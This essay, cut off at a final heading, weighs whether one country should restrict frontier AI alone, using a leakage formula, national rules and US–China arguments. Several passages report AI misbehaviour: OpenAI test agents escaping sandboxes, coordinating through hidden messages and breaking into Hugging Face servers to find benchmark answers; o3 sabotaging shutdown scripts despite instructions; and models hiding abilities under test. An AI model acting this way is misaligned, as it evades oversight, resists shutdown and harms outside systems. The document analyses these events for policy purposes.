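# The case for and against unilateral national restrictions on frontier AI

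## What a unilateral restriction is, and who restricts frontier AI now

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the companies that build them, most of which are in the United States or China. Governments disagree about whether one country should limit its own developers while others leave theirs alone, and a hypothetical case shows why. If Congress halted a training run, the long computation that produces a new model, because officials judged that the finished model would be too dangerous, a Chinese laboratory might carry out much the same run some months later. The law would have delayed the model by those months, but it might also have changed which country had it first.

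How much good the law did depends on what the Chinese laboratory would have done without it. If the laboratory had planned the run all along, the American law did not cause it, and the delay is a gain. If it could do the run only because customers, investors or engineers left the halted American company, the law helped to produce the model it was meant to prevent. If the laboratory had hoped to train its model on the American model's outputs (distillation), the halt denies it those outputs and should slow it down too.

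A unilateral restriction is a binding limit or duty that one jurisdiction puts on frontier AI without waiting for others to do the same. Leakage is growth of the restricted activity elsewhere that the restriction causes, and the leakage rate is that growth divided by the cut at home. Training runs that Chinese laboratories start because of an American law count as leakage, but runs they would have done anyway do not. A country's lead is the number of months by which its best models are ahead of a rival's, and Chinese runs can shrink the American lead even when they are not leakage.

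The problem arises mainly for rules on building models. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026), a working paper for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, separates these from rules on using AI. A ban on AI in hiring decisions works inside a country's borders whatever its neighbours do. Koonin argues that development is global because researchers publish the knowledge and cloud companies rent out the computing power, so "no jurisdiction can unilaterally constrain what capabilities exist". That is a good argument against expecting a national law to keep a capability out of the world forever. It has less force against a law meant to delay one, and Koonin's example of a training run that nobody could detect, a 70-billion-parameter model on a rented cluster, is well short of the frontier.

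Rules on development come in four main kinds:

- Disclosure duties make developers publish or report their safety practices and incidents, without limiting what they build.
- Testing and audit duties make developers check a model for dangerous abilities, or hire an outsider to check their work.
- Licensing forbids an activity until a public authority has approved it.
- Capability limits forbid, cap or delay building or releasing models beyond some level.

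Only a capability limit, or a licence that the authority refuses, would stop the training run in the example. Legislators have mostly chosen lighter restrictions. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary codes by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that OpenAI publicly advocated licensing in 2023. By June 2026 the nine had converged on four modest duties: write a safety framework, publish it, assess the risks of each model and reduce them. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down a dangerous model completely. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes that requirement.

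### A formula for the net effect

The main quantities in the dispute fit into one line:

N = D(1 − L) + F

D is the cut in dangerous activity at home, L is the leakage rate, F is the total cut that other countries make because of the example, and N is the net cut for the world. Leakage adds D × L of dangerous activity abroad, so D(1 − L) of the domestic cut remains.

Suppose a law cuts dangerous activity at home by 100 units and the leakage rate is 0.3. Thirty units reappear abroad and 70 stay cut. If the example leads other governments to cut 20 units of their own, the net reduction, N, is 90. If the leakage rate is instead 1.1 and no other government follows, the law stops 100 units at home and causes 110 abroad, so N is −10 and the world would have been better off without the law. Leakage could exceed 1 if a rival government took the halt as its chance to pull ahead and paid for runs it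 would not otherwise have funded.

These numbers are invented, but by the formula, the law helps whenever L is less than 1 + F/D. If a country expects no imitators, the law can help even with substantial leakage, as long as the rate is below 1. If imitation removes 20 units for every 100 cut at home, the law helps at any leakage rate below 1.2. The rate can even be negative if foreign developers rely partly on the leader's work. At L = −0.2, the same law removes 120 units before counting any imitation.

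The size of D matters as much. A disclosure duty may drive nobody abroad and still achieve little, because it stops little.

The formula leaves out two things, one of which is who ends up ahead. If the United States leads China by eight months and China's pace does not change, a three-month halt leaves an American lead of five months and a ten-month halt puts China two months ahead, yet N could be positive in both cases. Commentators disagree about how much this matters. Koonin thinks it matters enormously who is at the frontier, because American developers answer to courts, voters and the press. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, an essay against current US policy, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that a country's success will depend on how widely and safely AI spreads through its industry, and that no nation can keep the gains of arriving first to itself.

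The formula also treats all activity as equally dangerous, when one careless developer may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose four frontier developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and a fifth has a 10% chance. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99⁴ × 0.90, or about 13.5%. A country that stopped all four careful developers would lower it only to 10%. If some of their money and staff then moved to the careless one and raised its chance to 14%, the world would be in slightly more danger than before, even though the policy would look very successful if measured by training runs.

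### The position in December 2026

The European Union has the broadest binding law outside China. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess risks, run adversarial tests and report incidents. On 2 August 2026, regulators gained powers to enforce these duties.

The US federal government relies on voluntary arrangements. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give federal evaluators access to models before release, and its drafters ruled out reading it as a licensing scheme. After the large developers met officials at the White House in August, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the government had kept its rulebook for frontier models private, which displeased smaller laboratories. The government has not always kept to the voluntary approach. On 12 June the Commerce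 Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. The department later reversed the ban on Fable 5. By the start of July the administration had extended the restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. The order to Anthropic was binding and unilateral, but it restricted who could use two finished models and did not stop the company from training new ones.

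The main federal instrument is now the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. ("Super intelligence" is the term Trump has told federal agencies to use for AI.) Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers. First, each company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure the models do not break into outside systems. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator also checks it. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

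The accord creates no legal requirement. Trump described it as morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves, though under the text Congress or an agency might still turn the measures into law. The accord also names no common auditor or testing method, as Kumari pointed out in *US AI accord*, so two companies could both pass an audit without meeting the same standard.

US officials met the accord's signatories on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), which reports the substance of the White House statement, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards, and they "will aim" to have held a first board committee meeting on compliance. A company that missed these dates would face embarrassment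 but no penalty. The accord includes a general promise to fix what the auditor finds, but it does not oblige a company to stop training after a bad audit. In the formula, the six companies choose the value of D.

The Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force, has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), so its report is due around the start of February. Congress has passed no frontier AI law, and one of the pending bills, the FRONTIER Act, is still being revised. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) expect the states may move faster, even though Democrats won both houses in the November elections.

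California's disclosure law for frontier AI has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in 2027. Illinois has approved a bill that requires outside audits as well as disclosure.

The United Kingdom has no statute aimed at frontier models. Its AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, tests AI systems, including foreign ones such as Kimi K3 from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

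### China's own controls

Chinese AI developers work under national rules, though American arguments against acting alone often assume they don't. China regulated recommendation algorithms in 2021, synthetic media in 2022 and generative AI services in 2023. The 2023 rules require a company to pass a security assessment and file its model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering a generative AI service to the public. Companies had filed more than 700 large models by the end of 2025, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. They must display the filing numbers on their products and, since September 2025, label AI-generated content. The regulator can fine, suspend or blacklist a provider.

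This testing duty works somewhat like a licence, and it has delayed Chinese companies. In 2023 they held back chatbots for months while the regulator finished its rules, and released several major products only after the rules took effect in August, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report. Beijing was willing to accept this delay even though American companies were already selling in the field.

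The newest measures concern agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In May 2026 the internet regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a security risk. It requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by their agents. Officials are also drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, believes it would be the world's first.

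In addition to the binding rules, TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee that works under the regulator's direction, has issued a series of guidance documents. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, describe TC260 as China's most influential AI standards body and read the second edition of its framework as a roadmap for future standards. In the first edition, in 2024, TC260 already said that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. The third edition came out in September 2026, in Chinese and English.

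TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) raises concerns that closely match those of American laboratories. It states that AI already shows a self-accelerating tendency, including recursive self-improvement (AI systems doing the research that produces their successors), and that the speed and direction of AI development might escape human prediction and control. It cites reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, hid their abilities when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. Its remedies are mostly managerial. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, likens the section on agents to a personnel system in which each agent gets an identity, only the permissions it needs, human approval for risky actions, and a procedure for its retirement.

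None of these measures limits what a laboratory may build. The framework only makes recommendations, and its drafters call promoting innovation the top priority. The filing rule applies to services offered to the public, so a laboratory that trains a very capable model and keeps it in-house doesn't have to file anything. Much of what the regulator polices is content, which has little connection to catastrophic accidents. The Chinese government has not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies, and since early 2026 it has pushed for AI in every industry. The Chinese laboratory in the opening example could repeat the halted American run without breaking any of these rules, and would have to deal with the regulator only when it wanted to launch a product in China.

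Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that if American caution ever depended on Chinese reciprocity, "the reciprocity had already been there". Thorbecke similarly argues in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that China's rules are burdensome, so American lawmakers can no longer use China as an excuse for doing nothing. Both are right about disclosure, testing and review before launch, where a US law would require little of American companies that Chinese ones do not already face in some form. But there is no reciprocity yet on capability limits, so the argument does not extend to them.

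Chinese officials say they want common rules. In its framework, TC260 calls for work on shared norms against catastrophic AI risks. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in September that "no single country or enterprise can develop effective solutions on its own", as ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reported. TC260 also lists export controls, which "individual countries" use to cut off supplies of chips and software, among the safety risks of AI.

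## The case against acting alone

Opponents of unilateral restrictions include American politicians, defence scholars and a group that campaigns to outlaw superintelligence. None of them sets out the whole argument in steps, but together their statements supply five premises:

1. Other countries, above all China, will not stop building frontier AI because one country does.
2. A restriction in one country therefore moves development abroad or hands a rival the lead.
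3. It matters who leads, for military power, for political freedom and for the safety standards that prevail.
4. If one unrestrained developer can cause a catastrophe, restraint by another does not prevent it.
5. A country that has fallen behind has less influence over any later agreement.

The list contains two separate arguments. Premises 1 and 4 make restraint look futile, because someone else would cause the catastrophe anyway. Premise 1 and the remaining premises make restraint look harmful, and this second argument would apply even if AI carried no risk of catastrophe.

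Premises 1, 2 and 5 are predictions about governments and companies, so events could prove them wrong. Premise 3 combines predictions with a judgement about which government should have power. Premise 4 is close to a truism, but people disagree about what follows from it.

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, briefly made the case against acting alone on 15 September 2026, three days after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development. Johnson told reporters there could be no moratorium "because then we will lose our edge to China" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). On CNN the previous weekend he had gone further, saying that China "will overlap" the United States if the government began to regulate AI development (Murphy, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, 2026). Yet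 on the 15th he also said that the country needed independent auditors and transparency from developers.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who manages the AI relationship with China, is also less opposed to rules than his language suggests. FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* reports that he told a House committee the same day that Congress should not exempt AI labs from liability, because making creators answer for what they build is the best way to guarantee safety. Liability is a burden the United States would place on its own developers without waiting for China. Both men are arguing against capability limits, and their argument needs further reasoning before it applies to audits or lawsuits.

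### Whether others would carry on

The most detailed case for premise 1 comes from *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, July 2026), published by the National Institute for Public Policy, a defence think tank in Virginia. Dodge and Hochberg write about treaties, and argue that Beijing favours international controls on AI for two reasons. First, it intends to cheat, knowing that American institutions would enforce a treaty at home while the Communist Party made sure that nobody obeyed it in China. Second, it is behind in models and hardware, so it gains from anything that slows the others while it speeds up. The argument applies with more force to unilateral restraint, because if China would break a promise to slow down, it is unlikely to slow down without having made one.

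Their evidence is thinner than their confidence. For China itself they rely mainly on its record under trade agreements, and they take the rest from Germany under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union in the Cold War. They also argue that inspectors could not check compliance, because one model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon with no visible change. (A footnote discloses that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the section with this point, which the two authors edited.)

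Muhammad Amir, a researcher at Deakin University, also thinks verification is the obstacle. In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, he writes that each government would have to slow down without knowing whether its rival had. He makes an exception for restraints that benefit a country whatever its rival does, such as requiring a human to authorise lethal force, because an army whose systems escalate without permission endangers itself first. Some rules for AI developers may qualify too. A country that stops its laboratories' agents from breaking into its own companies' networks benefits even if no other country does the same.

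Chinese commentators make the same prediction about Americans. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, reports that several experts see Amodei's call to slow down and Johnson's refusal of a moratorium as two ways of containing China. "No company will actually slow down," said Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, who thinks each company wants the others to slow while it keeps going. Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming edge.

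CafeF's *Huawei* (2026), a Vietnamese report that draws on Reuters, attributes this reading to some Chinese researchers and commentators as well as state media. They have some grounds for it, since Amodei paired his proposal with a call for tighter chip controls against China.

When each side expects the other to race, both race, and each can then cite the other's racing as proof that it was right. Two kinds of game produce this outcome. In a prisoner's dilemma, each government would rather race even if it knew the other had slowed down. In an assurance game, each would rather slow down if it could be sure the other would too. Dodge and Hochberg describe China as a player in a prisoner's dilemma, in which case premise 1 is true whatever the United States does. In an assurance game, whether China stops depends partly on what Americans do first. The Global Times interviews fit either game,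 because a government that expects to be tricked behaves much like one that is planning a trick.

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, gave a reason for continuing to develop AI that has little to do with distrust. At a conference in Shanghai on 17 September, he said that American developers, with their massive computing power, may perceive risks that Chinese developers cannot. Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could feel those risks too, according to The Standard's *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet*. He also wanted a balance between development and risk. In ITHome's account of the full exchange, he said Chinese companies might then come to feel as the leading American ones do.

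Xu has a commercial interest in a faster pace, because Huawei is China's main domestic supplier of AI computing equipment. He also does not speak for the whole country, since the standards committee TC260 already lists runaway self-improvement among the risks. But if he is right about the companies, they will continue for now regardless of what Washington does, and might become willing to stop later.

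A Chinese decision to limit or delay frontier training would disprove premise 1, at least in its absolute form. China has made no such decision. The closest case is the 2023 delay to Chinese chatbots, which affected commercial products rather than the models behind them.

### Whether a restriction hands over the lead

The "therefore" in premise 2 is not justified without more facts. China could continue while the United States paused and still be behind when the pause ended, if the pause was short or if Chinese progress depended on American work. The premise needs evidence on both points.

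In June 2026, David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", put the American lead at only six to nine months and warned that overregulation could lose the race (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). A small lead makes any delay look dangerous. But a lead of that size would survive a two-month delay if the Chinese pace did not change, so his warning is a much stronger argument against a long halt than against a short testing period.

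Other writers doubt that Chinese AI would keep advancing at the same pace if the United States slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that slowing down is more compatible with keeping the lead than many people think, partly because Chinese laboratories would have less to copy. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, reaches a similar conclusion based on the American advantage in compute. The psychologist Gary Marcus raised a different objection in *An open letter to David Sacks*, writing that China is closing the gap, but not because the United States has too much regulation. The gap has narrowed without any federal law on frontier AI, so the narrowing so far is poor evidence about what such a law would do.

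ControlAI, the group that campaigns against superintelligence, applies premise 2 to a specific proposal, a ban on new data centres in the United States. It uses "superintelligence" for AI powerful enough to outsmart and outcompete humanity. Leahy and Alfour, in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, call the ban "unilateral disarmament" and list ways around it:

- Companies could spend the money on better algorithms. Leahy and Alfour cite an estimate that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, may have cost about $43,000 to train, and that an equivalent model now costs about $73.
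- They could run more powerful models in the data centres they already have.
- They could build abroad, for instance in the United Arab Emirates.

Only building abroad counts as leakage. The other two reduce D, the cut in dangerous activity at home, because American companies would continue that activity at home by other means. A ban could therefore fail even if no company left and no rival sped up.

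Amir offers the chip controls as evidence that capability migrates. The United States restricted China's access to advanced chips, and within a year the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone. His example doesn't quite fit premise 2, because those controls denied China supplies that it then had to replace. A limit on American laboratories would only deprive China of a leader to follow.

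A lack of restrictions can also erode the lead. American agencies said on 8 September that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens (the units of text that models process) from American models, according to Bloomberg's *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*. At a hearing a week later, Bessent called distillation "a polite scientific word for steal" and also called for more open American models, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. Anyone can download an open model, including the companies he was accusing. Leahy and Alfour argue that American companies have given strategic assets to the country's opponents in several ways, including open releases, published techniques and poor security. If they are right, binding security rules would be a unilateral restriction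 that protects the lead, so premise 2 cannot be true of every restriction.

### What the leader gains

Bessent said of the military stakes on 8 September that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter", not even the large American defence budget. Dodge and Hochberg make a more concrete argument, pointing out that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found thousands of unknown security flaws across every major operating system and browser. They also describe an espionage campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to do 80 to 90% of the work against about 30 targets. Roughly four of the intrusions succeeded.

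That is good evidence that AI confers power. It is weaker evidence that staying ahead is the remedy, because America's lead did not stop Chinese spies from using an American model.

On political freedom, Bessent told the House committee that it matters "whether the good guys or the bad guys have this". The investor Marc Andreessen went further in an essay against AI safety regulation, calling Chinese global dominance the greatest single risk of AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which describes how technology companies have used the China argument, quotes him. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate in 2018 that limits on areas such as facial recognition would make Americans fall behind Chinese competitors. People with money at stake can be right, but their testimony deserves less weight, and for at least eight years the premise has been convenient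 for companies facing regulation.

The claim about safety standards has two parts. Dodge and Hochberg worry that Beijing would set international rules through its proposed World AI Cooperation Organization. Others expect a leading American company to be more careful than a leading Chinese one. That is harder to assume since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test this summer.

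All these benefits depend on the leader being able to control what it has built. Leahy and Alfour argue that data centres and current models are useful to armies, scientists and businesses, so a country that gives them up alone becomes weaker. But they consider superintelligence uncontrollable, and argue that a system that could stage a coup threatens its own government first. They therefore oppose an American ban on data centres and say it is good for countries to ban superintelligence unilaterally. For data centres and other dual-use technology, they want agreements that take effect only when enough countries have joined.

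### One unrestrained developer

Leahy and Alfour write that a "plan which still allows adversaries free to build ASI cannot prevent ASI" (artificial superintelligence). This is correct about prevention, but a policy can lower a risk without removing it.

Suppose the United States and China have one frontier developer each, and each developer has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the other. If both continue, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. If the American developer stops, it is 10%. Now suppose each developer's chance is 90%. If the American developer stops, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls from 99% to 90%, which is the same cut of nine percentage points, though it looks almost pointless. If each developer's chance is p, the cut is p(1 − p).

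This assumes that American restraint leaves the Chinese developer's chance unchanged, which anyone who defends racing on safety grounds has to deny. In the 10% example, an American halt would have to raise the Chinese chance above 19% before carrying on became the safer choice. That might happen if staff and customers moved to the Chinese developer, but its chance might also fall if it had no leader to copy. Opponents of restraint seldom say how much they think a halt would change the Chinese chance.

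Premise 4 also applies to the winner of a race. If one developer is enough to cause a catastrophe, that developer may be American, and finishing first does not protect anyone from the catastrophe. Dodge and Hochberg themselves cite evidence for this worry, from tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even after researchers had instructed it to allow the shutdown. Dodge and Hochberg write that such systems are developing "a mind of their own", but still conclude that the United States should go as quickly as possible.

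Winning also doesn't stop the loser from building the same thing later. To prevent that, the winner would have to use its lead to keep rivals from catching up, which is a sixth premise that few people state. Dodge and Hochberg, who state a version of it, want the United States to deny China advanced chips and manufacturing tools as broadly as possible, though they cite estimates that these chokepoints have a half-life of five to ten years. If the denial worked, it would also make an American slowdown safer.

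### Influence over a later agreement

Bessent stated premise 5 in Beijing on 14 May 2026. He said that because the United States was in the lead, it could have "wholesome discussions" with China on AI, and he doubted that the same discussions would take place if China were that far ahead (Avcioglu 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*).

Since then the talks have produced modest results. The two governments have agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, and in November Bessent said he expected them to exchange practices for testing models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue includes no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). When Trump agreed to the channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add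 guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The American lead may have helped bring about the talks, but the wish to keep it has also been a reason for the United States not to offer to slow development.

Premise 5 also conflicts with the strongest version of premise 1. If China would cheat on any agreement, as Dodge and Hochberg believe, then influence over the terms is worth very little, and so is the bargaining power a country would lose by falling behind.

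Xu's remarks suggest that Chinese companies may share American fears only when their models are as capable. If so, agreement may become easier as the gap closes, which would count against Bessent's view. Nobody can check either view against experience, because the United States has been ahead throughout.

A larger problem is that people who hold premise 5 do not say when a lead is big enough to use. Zilan Qian of GovAI, an AI governance research centre, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, she writes that none had a clear answer and that American policies imply a larger lead is always better. She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of development. Officials could answer her by saying how many months' lead would be enough for them to accept a limit.

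## The case for acting alone

Few people who defend acting alone would make it their first choice. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an invented dialogue, the supporter keeps proposing a slowdown in both the United States and China, and the opponent keeps objecting that a unilateral pause would let China race ahead. But the supporter's plan requires China's agreement, and without it a government must still decide what to do about its own laboratories.

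Defenders give five independent reasons not to wait. First, the danger appears earliest where the best models are, so the cut at home (D) removes much of it. Second, foreign laboratories learn from the leader and slow down when it does, which makes the leakage rate (L) small or even negative. Third, a rule that works shows other governments that such rules are practical. Fourth, a government that restrains its own companies can ask for the same abroad without hypocrisy. The third and fourth effects would raise F, the cuts that other countries make. Fifth, and separately from the formula, racing without rules makes the racing country itself less safe.

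### The danger starts where the best models are

The best evidence for this claim is the break-in at Hugging Face. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The models had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products and ran in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents could install software through an internal service that was connected to the internet. In May, during training, agents began leaving one another messages in files on that service, and then used it to get online.

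By July the agents were dividing up the work and sharing what they found. Many were stuck on a test called ExploitGym. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the break-in came from those 198. The agents looked for answers on other companies' computers.

At Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 production servers, took production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, another cloud company, and into a user's account on a third service. The agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems as well. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, said the agent "wasn't trying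 to break things", according to Fortune (2026).

A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this. No country's law on selling or using AI would have applied to it. Only a government with authority over the laboratory could have made the tests safer. Anthropic and Meta, which are also American, later said that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

OpenAI had early warnings. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call let the test continue. The break-in at Hugging Face began two weeks later. OpenAI did not link its agents to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it. As Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), the company found out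 when it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

California's disclosure law, SB 53, was in force throughout. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and they can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate it, according to CalMatters (2025). Every three months, developers must also send the state an assessment of the risks from their internal use of models (AI Safety Newsletter, *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*), and they must report a critical safety incident within 15 days. None of these rules required OpenAI to stop a test. The 15-day deadline would have changed little, because OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, a day after making the connection.

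A stricter rule could have required a company to suspend a test whenever agents leave their sandbox, and to resume only after a review by someone outside the team. That should have stopped the activity in late May, or on 27 June at the latest. The rule could also have required an inspection of the sandbox before any test with reduced safeguards, and let investigators choose what to investigate. OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026), so their assignment left out the warnings of May and June.

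Such rules would bind only American laboratories. If a Chinese laboratory's agents escaped next year, the American duty to suspend the test would not apply, and Hugging Face would be as exposed as before. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to match its own soon. As long as only American laboratories have models capable of such an escape, American rules reduce the danger worldwide. Once others catch up, those rules will cover a shrinking share of the danger, so this argument for acting alone is strongest now and weakens as the American lead shrinks.

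### Followers learn from the leader

The director of PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier development, wants a global pause but thinks an American pause alone would still slow AI development worldwide. She argues that foreign laboratories would take longer to reach the same insights without American frontier research to imitate. She offers this as a personal view, not the organisation's position.

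*America First*, an essay from the weeks after the Hugging Face incident, reaches the same idea from a tension in what Americans say about China. Some of the people who warn that China will overtake the United States if American development slows also say that Chinese laboratories progress by copying American models. A laboratory that depends on copying can keep up, but it may not be able to take the lead. If so, pacing American models might slow progress everywhere, without a treaty.

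The essay calls this speculation and says that measuring the share of a foreign model's abilities that derives from public American models would settle it. Nobody has measured this share well. Chinese laboratories have also invented techniques that American ones now use, so it is presumably well below 100%.

The essay also suggests that American companies could preserve their lead by publishing new capabilities more slowly while continuing to progress internally. That would leave imitators with less to copy, but it would not prevent another incident like the Hugging Face one, because OpenAI had not released the model responsible. The rule that best slows imitators may therefore not be the one that makes laboratories safer.

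Followers may also slow down less than the leader does. Suppose the United States leads by eight months and halts for six, while China progresses at half its usual speed. China makes three months' worth of progress during the halt. The world's best models arrive six months later than they would have, as PauseAI argues, but the US lead shrinks to five months.

Some people who want an international agreement oppose a lone pause because it would shrink the pausing country's lead. Laboratories in a tight race have less time for safety work when their systems become most dangerous, and a country that pauses early uses up time that it might need more later. This objection loses its force if China pauses too, or if Chinese laboratories feel less hurry once the leader has stopped. Defenders of a lone pause have to show that one of these responses is likely, or that the delay is worth a smaller lead.

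### A working rule shows what rules cost

A country that successfully regulates frontier AI disproves the common government objection that doing so is impractical or ruinous. *Regulate or Compete?*, a newsletter post written when GPT-4 was the leading model, adds that early audits and reporting duties teach officials how the models work, which lets them write narrower rules later. It predicts that these requirements would slow research very little. Other countries can then copy the rules and avoid the first country's mistakes. The US ban on CFC aerosols, which came nine years before the Montreal Protocol, makes it plausible that others would follow.

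*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites the regulatory sandbox, in which firms try out new products under supervision, as a rule that spread by example. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority pioneered it in 2015. Participating firms' funding rose by 15%, and more than fifty countries have since adopted the model. But a sandbox eases a regulatory burden that firms already carry, which makes it easier for other countries to copy than a rule that adds one.

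The American states are a closer comparison, since New York and Illinois followed California in passing disclosure laws. But disclosure places only a light burden on developers, and no government has yet tried a capability limit that others could copy.

A country's example can also discourage others from restricting AI. If a country halted training and its companies moved away or its rival overtook it, other governments would see that restraint had hurt it, and some might drop planned rules. F would then be negative. Abiri concedes that badly designed rules are costly. He cites Dodd-Frank, the American banking law that followed the 2008 crisis, which raised the sector's costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest. He also reports that British ministers delayed a comprehensive AI bill for fear of scaring off investment.

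A government that wants imitators should therefore begin with cheap rules, but these also tend to cut the least dangerous activity at home.

### Asking others to do the same

Shortly before the US–China talks on AI in September 2026, the state broadcaster China Central Television published a post that many observers read as Beijing's conditions. One was that if the United States wanted to talk about rules, it first had to prove that they worked equally well against its own companies. The broadcaster suggested that Washington should investigate those companies and subject them to outside audits before asking China to restrict its models.

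*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report by the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that the United States has already taken most of the steps involved in acting alone. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI, and Illinois will require audits from January 2028. The federal government has also delayed American models, while its unpublished framework exempts Chinese open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. But the Chinese government cannot verify that the framework binds anyone.

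Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, thinks Americans could influence China by being honest about what they observe and what they are doing about it. She considers the Hugging Face attack the most visceral evidence so far of what losing control of advanced AI could look like. The Center for American Progress goes further, suggesting that the United States might publish research on keeping models under control even if China published none, because Chinese developers might build it into open models, which would make Americans safer too.

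Bessent said on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He treats Chinese restraint as a precondition for American restraint, and Chinese state television takes the reverse position. If both governments mean it, one of them has to move first. The Chinese condition is fairly easy for the United States to meet, because it concerns investigations, disclosure and audits and does not require a pause.

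Consistency removes an excuse, but it doesn't give China a reason to agree. The Center for American Progress supposes that Chinese leaders fear a reckless American laboratory more than their own companies, which they believe they can control. If that is right, strict American rules would relieve the fear that might bring China to negotiate, and Beijing wouldn't have to offer anything in return. American restraint helps to win an agreement only if Chinese leaders also worry about Chinese models, or want something else that Washington can still withhold.

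### Racing can harm the racer

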